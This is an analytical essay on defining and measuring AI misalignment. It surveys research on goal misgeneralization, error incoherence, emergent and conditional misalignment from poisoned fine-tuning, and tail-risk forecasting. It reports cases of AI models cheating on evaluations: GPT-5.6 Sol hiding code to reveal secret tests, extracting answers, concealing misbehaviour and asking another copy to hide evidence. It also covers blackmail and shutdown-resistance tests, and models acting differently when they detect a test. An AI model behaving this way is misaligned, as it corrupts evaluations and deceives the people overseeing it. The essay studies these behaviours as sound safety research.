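In *Goal Misgeneralization* (DeepMind, 2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues usefully adapt the definition. They call a model capable of a task in a particular setting if someone can tune it to do the task well there quickly, compared with learning the task from scratch. For Codex, the setting would include the buggy examples. An evaluator could briefly fine-tune it on prompts that pair buggy examples with correct continuations, then test it on new ones. Rapid improvement would show that Codex could write good code after bad examples, and slow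 improvement would support the robustness explanation.

The difficulty is then to define "quickly". Barnes faced the same problem when a reader asked whether improvement after fine-tuning is a sign of misalignment. She replied that it can be, and gave the example of a model that gets better at adding one-digit numbers after minimal training on three-digit ones. Such training would probably have revealed what the model already knew. But she had no precise definition of "minimal", and said it would be good to have one.

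### Knowledge that doesn't reach the output

The definition also lets an evaluator infer one ability from another. If a model can add three-digit numbers, and has to add single digits to do so, then it can add single digits. The same reader pointed out that an evaluator who sees only inputs and outputs can't know that the model has to add single digits. It might have memorised sums of larger blocks of digits instead. An evaluator has to look inside the model to know which tasks it needs for which others.

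Barnes conceded that some assumptions about the inside of the model are necessary. But she thought knowing something very close to X would be enough if the concern is whether a model could use its knowledge to outsmart people. She also thought a model might use knowledge to make plans without being able to state it, as people do with subconscious knowledge. In that case, no prompt or fine-tuning would bring it out, and the inference from another task might be the only way to find it.

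The reader replied that this kind of ability doesn't help to show misalignment under the definition, which requires that the model can output A. If a fact influences the model's plans but can't affect its answers, the model could not have given the better answer. That seems right, and it also means that the probing results of He and colleagues, who could tell from a model's internal activity whether a sentence was grammatical, wouldn't by themselves show that the same model's wrong answers about grammar were misalignment.

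### Nearly every avoidable error would count

The most serious problem with the definition is that it includes too much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always failed the bare car-wash question but usually got it right after a few lines of general instructions, so it was capable of the better answer. It could presumably also tell a user who wants good advice from one who wants bad advice. By this definition it was therefore misaligned, although nothing suggests that it did more than make a mistake.

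The same reasoning applies to a model that adds incorrectly after earlier wrong totals, or one that loses track of a request that arrives in pieces. Requiring that the model can tell what the user wants excludes few of these failures from counting as misalignment, because hardly anyone wants a wrong answer and any capable model can recognise that. The requirement matters only where users might reasonably want different things.

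Taken literally, the definition can even count faults outside the model as misalignment. When Anthropic's software dropped the most probable token in 2025, the output was worse than what the user wanted, even though the model was capable of the better reply. Barnes's signs have a similar problem, since she includes a better result at another temperature as a sign, and the operator, not the model, sets the temperature.

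A defender could say that the definition is deliberately broad because users lose out whenever a model could have helped and didn't, whatever the reason, and developers should try to reduce that loss. That aim is sensible, but "unused ability" would be a better name for the problem. "Misalignment" suggests that the model is working towards something else, and an avoidable error is not enough to show that.

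### Competently doing the wrong thing

Shah and colleagues count a failure in a new setting as goal misgeneralization only if the model keeps the abilities it would need for the intended goal and its behaviour fits some other goal that had worked equally well in training. Behaviour fits a goal, in their sense, if an observer can view it as doing the corresponding task well. The model doesn't need to have desires or an internal representation of the goal.

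One of their examples is a simulated agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it could follow an expert that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with one that always took a wrong order, the agent kept following it skilfully around obstacles while its score fell further below zero. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. They count only the first case as goal misgeneralization, because the stuck agent no longer did anything competently.

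They also tested Gopher, an older DeepMind language model. The prompt contained ten dialogues in which the model asked the user for two unknown values and then worked out a sum that included them. Gopher handled new sums with one or three unknowns correctly. Given 6 + 2, with no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" and then gave the right answer. It could do the arithmetic, and its behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

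The earlier *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) drew the same distinction with an agent that still got through the levels of a game but no longer went for the coin. It explains that the distinction matters for safety because an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal can cause arbitrarily bad results, while one that fails at everything does limited damage.

Codex doesn't fit the definition of goal misgeneralization well, because the definition requires that training rewarded the right thing. OpenAI trained Codex to continue files as their authors would have, bugs included, and it learned to do that, which wasn't quite what programmers wanted. The remedy is therefore to change what training rewards, for example by removing buggy code from the data or by using programmers' ratings of the model's output, both of which Chen, Tworek and colleagues suggested.

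Requiring that the model pursue another goal excludes random slips, but it still lets in many systematic errors, because an imaginative observer can find a goal that fits most repeated mistakes. The car-wash answers, for example, could be seen as skilful pursuit of the goal "choose the means of transport that suits the distance". Attributing a goal to the model is more convincing if it predicts what the model will do in new cases, such as recommending the car for a car wash 20 kilometres away and walking for one next door.

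### Systematic and incoherent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, avoid having to name a goal. In this study from Anthropic's Fellows Program, they ran models at least 30 times on each question and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average behaviour is from the right answer, and variance is how much its behaviour changes from run to run. The paper compares failures dominated by bias to misalignment and failures dominated by variance to industrial accidents. It defines error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance.

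The simplest case is a test that a model's code either passes or fails. If it passes in a share p of runs, and a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, then

bias² = (1 − p)², variance = p(1 − p), error = 1 − p

and the error-incoherence is p. For the bare car-wash question, where p was 0, the error is entirely systematic. With the four-step scheme p was 85%, so 85% of the remaining error is incoherent. The weights and the question were the same, which means that this measure, too, depends on the elicitation conditions.

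Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer. Among answers to the same science question, longer ones were also more incoherent but about as accurate, so the difficulty of the questions does not fully explain the pattern. Larger Qwen3 models made less incoherent errors than smaller ones on easy questions and slightly more incoherent errors on the hardest questions, though the latter trend was noisy. The researchers conclude that future failures on complex tasks are more likely to be inconsistent than to serve a stable goal.

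The measurements don't support a conclusion that broad. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that bias from a lack of ability differs from bias from a different aim. A model that can't multiply may give the same wrong product every time, and this perfectly systematic error has nothing to do with its goals. In a reply, the researchers' side accepted that the term "coherence" had confused readers and suggested the narrower "cross-sample error-consistency".

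It is also possible to mistake a deliberate failure for incoherence. By the formula above, a model whose code fails a test in one run out of 20 has an error-incoherence of 95%, even if it planted the bug on purpose in that run. Repeated runs can show whether a failure is stable, but not why the model fails. Averaging several answers can reduce unstable failures.

### Cheating and the ability of GPT-5.6 Sol

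These criteria all assume that an evaluator can measure what a model can do before asking why it did less. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that it couldn't measure the ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol without deciding how to treat a kind of misbehaviour.

METR gave the model its usual software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task rules out. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

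| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

*Transformer's GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* contrasts the lowest and highest of the three figures. The lowest puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

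Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times. It solves the task honestly twice, fails honestly three times and cheats five times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the evaluator leaves those runs out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. If a model must succeed at least 50% of the time to be considered able to do the task, this one qualifies only when cheating counts as success.

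If the question is how often the model could have solved the task honestly, the 20% is correct only if all five cheating runs would otherwise have failed, and the 70% only if they would all have succeeded. The 40% assumes that those runs would have succeeded at the same rate as the others. If a model cheats mostly when it is stuck, that assumption is doubtful, and leaving the runs out makes the model look too capable. Excluding cheating runs also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

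The evaluator has to decide what kind of failure cheating is before calculating a score for ability. Scoring it as a failure treats the model as unable to do the work, while scoring it as a success credits the model with the ability and treats the cheating as a matter of propensity, meaning what the model tends to do. The Codex definition can't settle this choice, because applying it requires knowing whether the model was capable of an honest solution, which is what the test was meant to find out.

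The definition does give an answer if A is something easier, such as stopping and reporting that the task isn't solved. Any model that can write code can do that, and METR would have preferred it to a stolen answer. If GPT-5.6 Sol could also tell that exploits weren't wanted, then cheating was intent misalignment, whether or not it could have solved the task. METR also observed that the model sometimes concealed misbehaviour, and OpenAI reported incidents that included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. This makes it more likely that the model could tell, because concealment, unlike a careless mistake, suggests that a model can recognise what people would object to.

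Which score to use also depends on the purpose. A company that wants working software should count the cheating as failure, because copying answers from a hidden file won't work when there is no file to copy. Someone assessing cyber risks should look at the exploits, because finding a way into hidden test code is a skill that attackers use.

Better tests would reduce the problem. METR thinks its harness prompts and task wording can affect how often models cheat, so clearer rules might help. But the models that Ben Sghaier and colleagues studied still gained from tests they had been told not to use. Fixing loopholes in the test environment would be more reliable, because the model would then have to solve the task or fail.

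In the meantime, METR had to rely on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI. From these, it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

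## Is a model misaligned if only unusual inputs bring out harm?

In the car-wash experiment, the model gave a bad answer by default and a good one with help. Safety researchers often face the reverse case, in which a model behaves well in ordinary conversations but does something harmful when given a particular input. On the best-case definition, that model can produce the harmful output. But almost any model can produce some harmful output, so meeting this definition doesn't settle whether the model is misaligned.

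### What one harmful output can show

Suppose a model playing an office assistant in a test writes a message blackmailing an employee. This may show that the model can write such a message, that it tends to do so in similar situations, or only that it followed its prompt.

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) define propensity as the tendency to attempt an act and capability as the ability to perform it. They compare research on whether AI systems "scheme", or covertly pursue misaligned goals, with 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language. Trainers had unconsciously prompted a chimpanzee called Nim to make the signs they hoped to see. Summerfield and colleagues think some tests of AI models make the same mistake.

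In one experiment, researchers told a model to answer wrongly whenever the right answer might provide dangerous information, and it did. The model could evidently underperform on purpose, but any model that follows instructions would have done so here. In a blackmail test like the one above, researchers put the model under strong pressure and closed off other ways of reaching its goal. That test shows that models can produce blackmail, but it gives little evidence of how often they would in a less contrived situation.

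A control experiment can help to show whether a model's harmful behavior comes from misalignment or from contradictory instructions. Some researchers have told a model to finish a task at all costs and also to shut itself down, and reported that it sometimes resisted the shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest giving a model an equally contradictory but harmless task, such as recommending one dessert after learning that another is better. If the model wavers just as often on the harmless task, the contradiction is enough to explain the resistance to shutdown.

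A model can fail by obeying, because developers want models to refuse some instructions. The remedy in that case is better training in what to refuse. But if a model does harm that nobody asked for, its developer has to find out where the tendency came from.

### How a narrow task can spread

The clearest examples of harm that nobody asked for come from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad task makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws and didn't mention them. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to selected questions unrelated to code 20% of the time, for example by praising Nazi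 ideology or recommending crimes. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions, while the newer GPT-4.1 gave them about 50% of the time after the same fine-tuning.

Betley and colleagues did not find this effect in models trained on secure code, or in models trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it, such as for a security class. They therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the training answers matters as well as their content.

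OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that strengthens with this kind of training. In ordinary text, the pattern is strongest in quotations from morally dubious characters, so OpenAI calls it a "misaligned persona". Further training on 120 examples of secure code brought the rate of misaligned answers back to 0%.

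OpenAI measured the 0% on one set of open-ended questions, so what looked like an easy cure may not hold for other inputs. Betley and colleagues had found that misaligned answers became more common when a question's format resembled the training data. Some models that had seemed unaffected gave misaligned answers when the prompt asked them to answer in Python code.

### Clean tests and hidden cues

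In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether three common remedies remove emergent misalignment or only hide it. The first is to mix the bad examples with harmless ones, and the second is to train the model on harmless examples afterwards. The third, inoculation prompting, adds a line to the bad training examples that makes the behaviour expected, such as a statement that the assistant is malicious. Developers hope the model will then behave badly only when that line is present.

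Each model answered eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", 100 times each. Another model judged whether the answers were misaligned. The models then answered the same questions with an added cue that resembled the training data but did not ask for anything harmful.

In one experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions and did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. But when the bored user was on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

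| Model and training | Cue | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes | Fishing trip instead of road trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | Answer as a Python string | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code, 10% helpful chat | Answer as a Python string | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats | Answer as a Python string | Near 0% | 0.41% |
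| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Wording about preparing a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The first row covers a single question, and the others average over all eight. The last row corrects the earlier finding that training on insecure code doesn't make a model broadly misaligned if the user asks for the insecure code. The correction may not apply to every model, since GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time after the same training and with the same cue.

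These results show a tendency rather than obedience, because asking for a Python string is not asking for harm, and the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same request. The size of the tendency varies widely. After 10,000 helpful chats, the rate of 0.41% amounts to about ten answers out of 2,400. Training on harmless examples afterwards left a trace of the problem, whereas mixing them in left most of it when the cue was present.

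Inoculation prompting had the least predictable results. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format, along with about 3,000 harmless examples. When they asked for the model's name in that format, it claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculation nearly eliminated this in most of their models, but when they put the inoculation line back, the rate rose to almost 100%. The opposite instruction, never to adopt an unexpected character, also brought the persona back at substantial rates. When they used a different inoculation line, only close copies of that line brought the persona back.

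Some of these tests can't show whether a model has a harmful tendency or is obeying the prompt, because a model that receives the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" may be playing the part. A test with trivia is more informative because its inoculation line told GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly and to handle everything else truthfully and helpfully. With that line in the prompt, 11.6% of its answers to the eight questions, none of which was a trivia question, were misaligned. The figure was 21.6% when the wrong answers in training came from another model instead of GPT-4.1 itself. In a similar test of DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 3.1% when the training examples included written reasoning and 18.4% in an earlier version without it.

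These experiments all used small-scale fine-tuning on deliberately bad data, and the researchers could choose good cues because they knew what the data contained. A developer who doesn't know that the training data includes a few bad examples would struggle to guess the cue. There is some evidence of the problem in more realistic training. Dubiński and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models that had learned to cheat at programming tasks. Safety training on chats reduced misalignment in chat tests to zero, but up to 70% of it remained when the models worked as agents.

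### Three standards for the same model

On a strict view, a model is misaligned if any input can bring out harmful behaviour. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) proves, within its own theoretical framework, that if a behaviour has any chance of occurring, some prompt can make it more likely. Training that makes a behaviour rarer without removing it therefore can't guarantee safety against someone who looks for that prompt.

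The strict view counts too many models as misaligned. The formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, so any harmful text could appear unless the software discards improbable tokens. The strict view is therefore useful only with a minimum probability, below which harmful text doesn't count.

Others would call a model misaligned only if its harmful behaviour is likely in deployment. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) partly supports this view, arguing that a model's benchmark scores don't establish how well a deployed system serves its users. It also warns that the figures companies already collect, such as clicks and completed tasks, measure the company's goals and can miss what matters to users. An evaluator who cares only about deployment therefore still has to look for harm deliberately.

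A third approach is to weigh likelihood by severity:

expected harm per conversation = Σ P(cue) × P(behaviour given cue) × severity

where the sum runs over the different cues and behaviours.

Suppose a model gives harmful advice in 20% of conversations where someone asks for advice as a Python string, and never otherwise. One conversation in 100,000 includes such a request. If the model has ten million conversations a day, 100 of them include the request and about 20 end in harmful advice.

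Under the strict view, this model is misaligned, but it would also be misaligned if the cue were a long string of nonsense that nobody will ever type. A nonsense cue matters mainly if someone could discover it and use it on purpose, which is the concern behind upper bounds on dangerous abilities.

If only likely behaviour counts, whether a model is misaligned depends on whether harm must be likely in a single conversation or over a day. A model that gives harmful advice in one conversation out of 500,000 is very unlikely to do so in any given conversation, but if it has many millions of conversations a day, it is practically certain to do so at least once a day. With 1,000 conversations a day, the same model would give harmful advice about once every 500 days. The daily standard therefore has the odd consequence that a model could come to count as misaligned just because more people use it.

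Weighting harms by severity handles this case better. Twenty insults a day might be tolerable in a product with ten million daily conversations, while twenty recipes with a poisonous ingredient would not be. But someone has to estimate the severity, and the weighted total can depend mostly on catastrophes whose probabilities are too small to measure well.

A single total also doesn't show how easily the risk could change. If a company builds a product that puts every request into a Python template, the share of harmful replies rises from 0.0002% to 20%. A useful report would therefore state separately how often the cue occurs and what the model does when it occurs.

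Expected harm is the best of the three standards for deciding whether to release a model. But it measures risk, whereas "misaligned" should describe the model itself. It is more accurate to state the condition and say that the hypothetical model is misaligned when people ask for advice as a Python string. However rarely people make that request, it is innocent, and the model responds with harm they didn't ask for.

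### How risk grows with the number of queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, study how rare behaviours that a small test misses can appear after release. They define a query's elicitation probability, p, as the chance that a reply to it shows the behaviour. If users send n queries and get one reply to each, then

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

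This is the attacker's formula for repeated attempts, with a separate probability for each query. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of harm, the aggregate risk is 0.1% for 1,000 queries and more than 99.99% for ten million.

Larger deployments also contain more extreme queries. Jones and colleagues found that if p is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, −log p often shrinks by about the same factor each time n increases tenfold. Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.01%, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has 0.1%. Then −log p has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it keeps falling by a quarter with each tenfold increase, the most dangerous query in 10,000 will have an elicitation probability of about 0.6%, and the most dangerous in a million about 5%.

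In their main tests, they used 100 to 1,000 queries designed to get dangerous chemical or biological information and forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time.

In another test, without attackers, they generated 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet various personalities and jobs in areas such as sales and medicine. The model then answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was harmful, such as gaining power or avoiding being shut down. For each question, they forecast the highest probability of the harmful choice under any of the prompts, and were off by five percentage points on average. When no prompt in the small test had made the harmful choice the more likely one, the average error was 14 points. Multiple-choice answers are also weak evidence of what a model would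 do in an actual job.

The forecasts assume that the test queries come from the same source as the later ones, and that danger increases smoothly towards the extreme. The invented model breaks the second assumption. A random test of 1,000 of its conversations has a 1% chance of including a request for a Python string. Without such a request, every elicitation probability in the test is zero, so there is no trend to extrapolate. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to capture the extremes. Their method is better suited to a behaviour that many inputs make slightly more likely than to one that only a sharply defined cue triggers.

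### Why the two kinds of evaluation need different inputs

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) describes a capability much as Harding and Sharadin do, as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried. An evaluator measuring a capability should therefore choose inputs that make the model try, however artificial they are. An evaluator measuring a propensity has to leave open whether the model will try, and use inputs like those in the situations of interest. The paper also argues that asking a model what it would do in an imagined situation doesn't show what it will do when it can act.

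A high capability score can't replace a propensity score. Across the models in *PropensityBench* (2025), general ability and safe behaviour correlated at only about 0.10.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) points out that a single propensity score depends on the mix of situations in the test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 40% of situations that put it under severe pressure and in 0.1% of ordinary ones. A test with equal numbers of each gives a score of about 20%. If only one in 1,000 real situations involves such pressure, the model will misbehave in about 0.14% of all real situations. Both figures are correct for their mix, but only the second estimates how often the model will misbehave in use.

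Propensity tests also need to be realistic because a model may act differently when it detects a test. Williams and colleagues looked for cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that someone was testing its alignment. They found this in 1.2% to 26.8% of its runs in two groups of alignment tests, but in only 0.018% of real conversations.

A deliberate search for harmful behaviour provides even less evidence of how often that behaviour occurs naturally, because the search keeps any input that works, however rarely anyone would write it. Jones and colleagues warn that searches can find behaviours too rare to occur in practice, and can also miss behaviours that do occur by looking in the wrong place. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, report that small, innocent changes in wording can change the probability of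 a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

An evaluator can learn the natural frequency from forced behaviour only by correcting for the forcing. Angell and colleagues draw replies from an altered version of the model that produces harm more often, then give each harmful reply a weight according to how likely the original model was to produce it:

estimated rate = average of [harmful × P(original) / P(altered)]

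Here "harmful" is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for any other. Suppose half of the altered model's replies are harmful, and each of these is 5,000 times less likely to come from the original, so it gets a weight of 1/5,000. The estimated rate for the original is then 0.5 / 5,000, or 0.01%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 50%. On the benchmarks tested, this method matched plain counting with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

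That gives the rate for one query, but estimating the rate for a whole deployment also requires knowing how often people send each kind of query. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) therefore starts from a stated distribution of prompts and estimates the probability of severe behaviour under it. Its estimates agreed closely with direct sampling where the researchers could compare the two, but they did not check the estimates for much rarer behaviours. Williams and colleagues propose a similar approach for real conversations, oversampling the risky ones and then correcting for the oversampling.

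These corrections can't help if none of the prompts contain the cue. A developer who knows that some of the training data was bad should add test prompts that resemble the bad data, as Dubiński and colleagues did, and report those results separately from the estimated rate in ordinary use.
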